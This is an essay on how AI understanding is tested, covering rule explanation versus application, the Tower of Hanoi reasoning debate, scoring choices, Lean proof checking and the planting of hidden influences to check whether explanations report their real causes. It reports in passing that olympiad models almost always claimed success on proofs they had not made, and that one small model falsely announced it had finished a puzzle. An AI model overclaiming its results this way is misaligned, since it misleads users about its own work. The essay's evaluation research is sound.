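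The ABAB example fits the formal model imperfectly. An interpretation marks strings as valid or invalid, and GPT-4o correctly judged that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. Its choice of word is an error in interpretation only if producing a word counts as declaring it valid. In that case, GPT-4o both accepted and rejected the same rhyme, which no single function can do. Mancoridis and colleagues allow for different ways of translating a model's output into a verdict, and they conclude that models have conflicting notions of the same concept. People also write lines that they reject on rereading, though they can usually revise them.

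Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer a different reading. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support, replace or overrule one another. With people, it is reasonable to expect somebody who explains a task well to be able to do it, because the two abilities usually go together. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support them. On this view GPT-4o's definition was more than a facade, since the model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise a violation of it. The mechanism for applying it may have been missing, inactive, misapplied or overruled, and the poem alone can't show which. (The word "soft" does sound rather like "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the wrong pair of lines influenced the choice.)

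Queloz and Beckmann support this with studies of models' inner workings. In one, by Rai and colleagues, language models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms overrode reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models had the ability even when they failed completely. Some potemkins could plausibly be failures of coordination too, but Queloz and Beckmann don't report that anyone has looked for the mechanisms behind the ABAB answer. Whether a mechanism is missing or only unused makes no difference to somebody who just wants a rhyming poem. It matters more to a developer, because they suggest that a missing mechanism calls for more basic training, while later training may be enough to bring an existing one into use.

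### Producing and judging

When GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme, it judged better than it wrote. Earlier research had emphasised the opposite pattern. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to generate good outputs without the understanding that a person would need to do so. They wrote the hypothesis as

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \ \Rightarrow\ u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon,$$

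where $g$ is performance at generating answers to task $t$, $u$ is performance on a test of understanding, and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably more.

West and colleagues measured understanding by asking models and people to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at generating answers but worse than people at choosing them. When choosing the best summary of an article, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high. In a second test, models answered questions about text they had written. West and colleagues assumed that people would do almost perfectly on their own writing.

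*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on judging and producing language that suits its context. For example, a good reply to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there is no such king. Many of the models were better at judging responses than at producing them, and judging an item correctly was only a weak sign that a model would also respond well to it.

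The gap was especially large for false assumptions like the one about the king, but the judging task there was easier by design because it stated the false assumption, while a model that had to reply had to detect it unaided. This part also covered only three older models. A gap in this direction is common in people too. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding generally came before production and exceeded it.

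The two sets of findings are compatible, because which role is harder depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that recognising a name in a list differs from recalling it, and that for many mathematical problems checking a solution is easier than finding one. But choosing between an excellent summary and a subtly wrong one can be harder than writing an acceptable summary. So a difference between the two scores is weak evidence that machines are peculiar unless people have also done both tasks, as they did in the first of the 2023 tests.

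### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on the models of 2026, so its failure rates describe systems that are now well out of date. Related tests suggest that the gap between stating and using a rule has not disappeared. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) found that two models could explain perfectly how to compare decimals but could not compare them reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, even used the test comparison as a worked example in its explanation and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

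*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests models on invented worlds with their own physical laws. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to apply a law of exponential decay across several areas of physics. None of the 15 trials passed the combined test, though some passed one or two of its parts. Typically, a model identified the decay correctly but then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. This looks like the interference Queloz and Beckmann describe, in which a familiar rule overrides the one the model has just stated. Unlike the haiku, an invented law has no textbook definition to recite, so a correct description is better evidence that the model grasped the law.

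A case in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) looks more like a slip. Models had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, and its written reasoning showed that it had grasped the pattern, but the word counts in two of its three pairs of sentences differed by one, and it scored 0.33. The much older Llama 405B copied its first three sentences to the end in reverse order and scored 1. Copying is a valid and rather clever way to apply the definition, since it makes counting unnecessary. The scores therefore measure the choice of method at least as much as any grasp of the pattern, and a model that counts would have more chances to slip in a longer text.

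## Long puzzles and the choice of what counts as failure

The more steps a task has, the more chances a solver has to make a mistake. Some puzzles take hundreds or thousands of steps, and a program can check every one of them. Evaluators can therefore agree on the reference answer but still disagree about what a wrong answer shows.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, set off a long argument of this kind. They gave language models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

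- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: make red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. They may only slide forward into the single empty space or reach it by jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- River Crossing: get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
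- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to return a complete list of moves. A simulator carried them out in order, checked each against the rules and compared the final position with the goal. It accepted any legal route, even a needlessly long one, but a single illegal move made the answer fail.

The study mainly compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and V3. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, on medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. With the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five disks almost every time, but the reasoning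 models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### One wrong move in a thousand

To move a stack of $n$ disks, you move the $n-1$ smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of $2^n - 1$. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

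Suppose that a solver gets each move right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a flawless solution is then $p^{\,2^n-1}$:

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
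| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A solver that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right looks competent at eight disks and hopeless at 12, although its accuracy per move is the same. To have an even chance at 15 disks, it could make only about one error in 47,000 moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest task that a solver with accuracy $p$ per step completes with probability $s$ has about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lengthens the task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

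A sudden drop in the score is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) expect scores to decline gradually if a model is reasoning algorithmically and to collapse abruptly if it is matching patterns. But the solver in the middle column of the table follows the right algorithm throughout, and its score still falls from 77% to 2% over four extra disks.

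Real models, however, don't have a fixed error rate. In the Apple study, the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50. A fixed rate that made half of all attempts fail by move 50 would let only 65% of five-disk attempts succeed, but Claude solved nearly all of them. The models must have made errors at a higher rate in the longer puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. This is odd because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve 10. At an error rate of 1% per move, 39% of attempts fail by move 50 and 37% get past move 100, so chance could explain a single pair of attempts, but it would be a poor explanation if the difference held on average over many attempts.

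Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed error rate fitted their data badly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier text, build up until they tip the model into a wrong symbol. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions and a task of length $c$, it becomes

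$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 50% at 100 moves. With a fixed error rate, it would be 71% at 50 moves and 25% at 200. This formula gives 94% and 16%, so accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models. One task asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with shuffled labels on the disks so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt gave a rule for choosing which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted well, which they take as evidence of accumulated small errors rather than failed reasoning. The fit alone can't establish the cause, since a different assumption about how the errors add up fitted about equally well. The formula failed on ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy was erratic until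 the prompt prescribed a single method. The model had perhaps been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

### What the critics got right

The most widely shared reply to the Apple study was a short paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that he had meant the paper as a joke. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismisses it as riddled with mathematical errors. But Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, points out that it also contained legitimate objections, one of them serious.

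River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team tested such puzzles anyway and counted every answer as a failure. Their simulator could not reveal the problem because it checked only the models' answers, not whether a solution existed. With six pairs there are only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ ways to place the people and the boat, so a simple program could have searched them all. The revised study drops these puzzles, though Shojaee and colleagues write only that the "puzzle dynamics" change at that size. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that a task was impossible, but he shows no answer in which a model recognised this.

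His objection about output limits is partly right. A move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the models could write at most 64,000. The 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit within that limit, but the 8,191 moves for 13 don't. The revised Apple paper stops at 12 disks, but the original went up to 20, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke. Solving the puzzle with 20 disks takes over a million moves, or about ten million tokens, so the models were certain to fail.

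The token limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, because it assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves after every move. After correcting this, he argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one model's output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some models evidently do stop early, which would explain unfinished lists but not the wrong moves that the Apple simulator found in the first fifth of the solution.

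Models normally pick each token partly by chance, so Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether this randomness caused the failures. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

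In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position already reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, not the length of the output. The experiment is evidence against output length as the cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the eight-disk puzzle still required 255 correct moves and one wrong move at any stage ended the attempt.

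When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at just four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Slips can't explain this, since no move broke a rule. It looks like a failure to plan, at least when two copies have to share the work.

The River Crossing results were very different once the test included only puzzles with a solution. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but the routine is easy because two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across, with every actor always beside their own agent. Length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles.

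One of the Apple results on River Crossing still holds after the impossible puzzles are removed. The models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and their first error came as early as the fourth crossing. A solver that fails more than half the time over 11 steps must get more than 6% of steps wrong on average, so these models seem to have had trouble with the safety rule itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled such puzzles easily, which suggests that only some models have this weakness.

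### Newer models

Sinha and colleagues measured how long models can carry out a task that requires no problem-solving. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, then had it add up the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 90% of the time with ten disks and 3% of the time with 15, although its error rate may differ between adding numbers and moving disks.

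In April 2026 Utsho and colleagues published tests of six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, yet it succeeded at harder levels of Checker Jumping than any other model. It and Gemini 3 Pro did best at River Crossing. A single scale of reasoning ability would not predict rankings that change from puzzle to puzzle.

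The label "collapse" covers any answer that was unreadable or incomplete within the token budget. The budget didn't grow with the puzzles, so the output limit Lawsen described may again have caused some of the collapses on the largest ones. The published checking procedure for Checker Jumping would also accept an illegal move. The rules allow a jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the procedure just checks that the space in between is occupied, so a jump over a piece of the same colour would pass. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the levels at which these six failed don't show the limits of current models.

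### Knowing the algorithm and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that giving the models the algorithm didn't help. They added step-by-step instructions for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Finding a method should take much more work than following one, so they saw this as a sign that models have trouble following logical steps.

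It could also mean that the models already knew the method, so the instructions added nothing new. To address this objection, the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less well known, and again saw no improvement. But the instructions they print for Checker Jumping describe a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and goes back if it leads nowhere. A model that follows them still has to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, gives the models the best strategy for each, which is a fairer test of following instructions.

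Lawsen asked for the algorithm instead of supplying it, by having four models write a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. A correct program shows that a model can express a general method, and the program's length doesn't depend on the number of disks. But writing it is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized the answer. A better test of whether a model can devise a method would be to change the puzzle's rules so that the textbook program no longer works.

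When a model writes the correct program and then makes a wrong move at step 50, its explanation is correct but doesn't describe what it did at step 50. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would let an evaluator accept a stated procedure in place of thousands of separate answers, provided that the system applies it reliably, which this model does not. The program is good evidence that the model has a method available, but not that it can carry out 32,767 steps by hand.

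The cause of the wrong move also matters. Tom, who explained fractions correctly and then divided carelessly, made a slip. A model might instead lose track of where the disks are, or track them correctly and still choose a bad move. *LEAD* separates these two errors by making the model write down the position after every move. When the model puts disk 5 on top of disk 3 on peg C, it has chosen badly if its record shows disk 3 there, and has lost track if its record shows the peg as empty.

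A model's earlier errors can also cause later ones. In a version of the adding task with one word per turn, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made on later turns. Lack of knowledge does not explain these mistakes, because the same models did better when the history was correct. Models with thinking switched on did not show this effect.

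*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure that was more than a slip. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and followed the rules for 22 moves. It then put disk 5 on disk 3, made about 40 more invalid moves, and ended at move 63 with the claim that all the disks had arrived. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six. A solver that understood the method could have noticed that 63 moves were far too few.

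### One answer, several scores

Suppose that a model explains the algorithm correctly, writes a working program, and then lists 255 moves for eight disks. The 50th move is illegal, and every other move is the one the algorithm calls for. The score depends on what the evaluator decides to count:

| What counts | Score | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list, all or nothing | 0 | Carrying out a long procedure without a slip |
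| The moves before the first error | 49 of 255 | Keeping going before the first slip |
| Each move, judged from the correct position | 254 of 255 | Choosing the next move |
| The program | Full marks | Stating a general method |
| The list, with permission to run code | Full marks | Solving the puzzle with a computer's help |

All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable if one mistake ruins the result, as in a proof or a bank transfer. It misleads when an evaluator takes a score of zero to mean a lack of understanding. Partial credit can also mislead, because a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle has the same opening moves as a smaller one. A model could earn credit by recalling those moves without being able to continue.

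The dispute over tools is partly about which system is being tested. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that runs code to a student who uses software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when people use it with such tools. Each position is consistent, but we can't use a score with tools to answer a question about unaided execution, or the reverse. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports Goedecke's objection that even when models work without tools, the puzzles test computer-like rule-following more than the reasoning needed for mathematics.

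Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. If a model solves ten of 25 puzzles, gets five wrong and stops early on the other ten, its score is 40% when stopping counts as failure and 67% when the unfinished answers are left out. The lower figure measures willingness to finish a tedious task as well as the ability to do it. The higher figure is inflated if the model gave up on the puzzles it couldn't solve. Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format, which may have removed some refusals. Reporting wrong and unfinished answers separately, as Utsho and colleagues set out to do, avoids this choice. If a puzzle has no solution, declining to solve it is the correct answer, but a checker that accepts only lists of moves can't give credit for it.

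The same scoring problem arises with people. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus defends the Apple study but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answers that we invented computers precisely because people make such mistakes. That is a good reason to expect more reliability from a machine. But few people would say that someone who explains the method and then misplaces a disk at move 50 doesn't understand the puzzle. A model that does the same should be judged the same way, unless its other answers show that it can't use the method at all.

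## Mathematical proofs that can be checked

When a model explains how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and then misplaces a disk, an evaluator can score the explanation and the moves separately. In a mathematical proof, the explanation is the answer. It sets out why a statement must be true, and a reader can check each step. Sometimes a program can also check the steps, as a simulator checks the moves of a puzzle.

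### A right number from a bad argument

Suppose an exam asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A pupil notices that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and concludes that the answer is 50², or 2,500. This is correct, so exact matching on the final answer would give full marks. But the argument is invalid, because a pattern in small cases can break later. For example, if you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the maximum number of regions inside the circle doubles with each added point from two points to five, giving 2, 4, 8 and 16, but with six points it is 31 rather than 32.

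A proof has to rule out such a surprise. Here one line is enough, because

$$(n+1)^2 - n^2 = 2n + 1,$$

and 2n + 1 is the odd number that follows the first n. Each new odd number therefore turns one square into the next, however far you go. Anyone with an answer key can mark the number, but marking the argument takes someone who can tell a valid step from an invalid one.

### Experts as graders

By early 2025, language models matched top human competitors in contests where the answer is just a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on writing full proofs for the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their four graders had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, with partial credit, for a maximum total of 42. The olympiad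 publishes no official solutions, so the team based its marking schemes on solutions from online forums and gave credit for other valid approaches.

Each model tried every problem four times. The best average was 12.6 points, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out after the problems were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models got 2.0 or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They often generalized from a few small cases without proof.

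One problem was to find all the whole numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly concluded that these were the even numbers, but then wrote 2 as its final answer, on the grounds that it had to box a single answer. A grader using only an answer key would have marked this wrong. The actual graders evidently didn't think QwQ had proved its conclusion either, since it averaged 0.0 on the problem.

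*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of graded proofs. Thirteen judges with similar backgrounds labelled 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, with written reasons, and accepted 43%. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If that tenth was typical, kappa was about 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the rules of the grid puzzles. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. But most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, so both judges probably missed some others, and the true rate may be higher.

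In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gave correct final answers about equally often on 112 problems that had a definite answer. When an answer counted only if it came with a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Models improved quickly as graders. In the olympiad study, o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions 23.8 points, while people gave them 1.2. GPT-5 later matched the human labels in the corpus 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did. However, three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs.

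### From olympiad problems to open ones

The scores for writing proofs soon went out of date. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formally stated research problems, reports that two AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* comes from his announcement on X.

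The following month Anthropic reported progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the rotation maps to itself. Every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions (more than one) has an invariant subspace. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether the same is true in Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. The paper constructs a transformation that has none.

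According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, experts had previously announced the opposite answer, a positive one. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen did so in 2013 but withdrew their paper after a gap in their argument came to light within days. Per Enflo posted another positive answer in 2023. Unlike these papers, Anthropic's came with a version that a computer had checked.

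### How a proof checker works

Proof checkers go back to Automath, which the mathematician de Bruijn created in 1967, as Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, recounts. The invariant subspace proof uses a newer system, Lean. Checking a proof in Lean works roughly like this:

1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
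2. They write the proof in the same language. Automated tools can fill in routine parts, but they must produce the missing steps in full.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the steps. It accepts each one only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or theorems that the kernel has already accepted.
4. The user prints the list of axioms that the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so any extra assumption appears in the list.

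If a proof checker works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Human graders can't guarantee this. Reviewers spent two months on Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

In 2025, models were still much worse at writing proofs that software could check than at writing proofs for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid prose proofs for almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems, while the best formal prover that Dekoninck and colleagues compared it with solved less than 19%. In August 2026, Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

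Proof-checking software can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. One text-handling function gave contradictory results depending on whether Lean used its definition or its compiled code, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on trusting the compiler. The invariant subspace proof uses only the three standard axioms, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate kernels accepted it.

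### Proving the wrong statement

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not "that the statement means what you think it means". Somebody still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the intended one.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from a set of competition problems. A period of a repeating sequence is a number of places by which you can shift it without changing it. The sequence ABCABC… has periods 3, 6, 9 and so on, so its smallest period is 3. To express that N is the smallest period of a sequence W, the formal version required

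$$\forall N' < N,\ \neg\,\mathrm{Periodic}(W, N'),$$

meaning that no number below N is a period. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. Zero is therefore a period of every sequence, and even N = 3 fails the test for ABCABC…. No sequence could satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them, true or false, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the problem.

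Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, for example by finding a counterexample. Some faults are counted more than once because they appear in several versions. Some faulty statements are trivial to prove and others are impossible to prove, so these faults can raise or lower a prover's score.

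The invariant subspace theorem depends heavily on the word "closed". A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence inside it, and the theorem covers only closed subspaces. Without that restriction it would be false. Applying the transformation repeatedly to any nonzero vector and collecting all the finite combinations of the results gives an invariant subspace too small to fill the whole space. The auditors at Go Check Yourself confirmed that the Lean statement requires closed subspaces of a Hilbert space. When they removed the requirement, the proof no longer passed.

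No program checks that the Lean version matches the paper. Anthropic lists a few differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate, but they concern the steps of the construction and not the final theorem.

One safeguard is to have other people write the statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 that did not express what was meant. Mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample against a statement that was already in the collection. Automated provers also help find bad statements, since many of their proofs and disproofs rely on a mistake in the wording. Sometimes the mistake is in the original problem, as when attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's questions showed that it needed several extra conditions.

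### Conveying the idea

A proof can be valid without showing why the result is true. Someone who adds the first 50 odd numbers one at a time has proved that they total 2,500, and a kernel would accept every addition, but the calculation doesn't show why the total is a square. In the olympiad study, nine of the 44 solutions to the geometry problem were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations. Petrov and colleagues complain that such calculations do little to help anyone understand the geometry.

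People can now obtain a checked proof without understanding it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise his second cousin's result in financial mathematics. Three weeks later he had more than 100,000 lines that the proof checker Isabelle accepted, though he calls himself "quite clueless" in the field.

Even experts may not find what they expect in a formal proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Claude's proof with the papers it is based on. Some intermediate results cover only the special curves the argument needs. These results are enough to prove the theorem, but a mathematician who wanted the general versions would have to look elsewhere.

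Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can follow. For the result on the Riemann zeros, two Anthropic mathematicians wrote a concise note for experts. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a walkthrough of the invariant subspace construction. No checker can score such texts, so human readers must again judge whether they convey the idea.

### Does a checked proof show understanding?

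One could argue that a correct proof is enough to show understanding. A proof completely justifies its statement, and people readily accept that a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture understands it. Ines could recite a correct explanation of 16/64 that she hadn't used because the method already existed, but an open problem has no known proof to recite. If a system proves one, asking whether it "really" understands may be asking for something that no test could detect in a person either.

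The opposing view is that deriving a result is only one ability, and that understanding also includes explaining it, simplifying it and using the idea elsewhere. A program that tried every possible string of symbols would eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, and few people would say that it understood any of them. But such a search for a five-page proof would never finish in practice, so a system that finds one in days must be good at choosing what to try. Still, a checker makes failed attempts easy to discard. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the published proof is just as valid, but readers can't tell from it that the other 999 failed.

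Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding by behaviour alone, but across a range of questions, and a proof answers only one of them. An evaluator could also ask which step fails without a certain assumption, whether there is a shorter argument, or what the method gives for a related problem. Someone who has only added up the first 50 odd numbers would have to keep adding to find the sum of the first 1,000, but someone who knows why the first n odd numbers add up to n² can say at once that it is a million.

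The invariant subspace paper offers some evidence of transfer. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude had read a construction from OpenAI's work on a more modest version of the problem. OpenAI kept the blocks of its construction separate, while Claude linked copies of a block through small disturbances. Claude had its proof nine days after reading the earlier work. Adapting an idea to a harder problem is much of what the second view requires. The paper is weaker evidence of Claude's ability to explain, because Anthropic's researchers helped improve the writing. It is therefore reasonable to credit Claude with real competence in this part of mathematics, but how reliably it would answer the follow-up questions remains open.

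A valid proof also doesn't have to show where its ideas came from, and a proof checker doesn't examine who should get credit for them. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (September 2026) reported on OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had corrected its announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish mathematicians, who said the method was theirs.

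## Hidden influences that explanations leave out

An explanation of a decision should report what led the person or model to it, whereas a proof can be sound however its author found it. Observers usually have no independent record of what led to a decision, but experimenters can create one by planting a cause, confirming that it changed the answer, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The planted cause is the ground truth, so experimenters don't need to know the right answer to the question.

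Suppose Ines correctly simplifies 26/65 to 2/5 on Monday. On Tuesday her teacher gives her the same exercise, after pencilling "3/5" in the margin as if somebody else had left it there. Ines writes 3/5 and explains that she divided the top and bottom by a common factor. The teacher knows about the pencil mark and can see that her explanation doesn't mention it. But Ines might have made a slip without looking at the margin, so the teacher would have to repeat the test with other exercises before concluding that the mark influenced her.

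### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

Psychologists used this design on people long before anyone tried it on machines. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone said it hadn't. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying to study the influence of smell.

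In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the target answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pair as a reason. They said, for example, that their mother used Tide. When asked about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect.

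Nisbett and Wilson checked those reports with an "awareness ratio", which allows for students who would have said Tide anyway:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{cued students who gave the target} - \text{uncued students who did}}.$$

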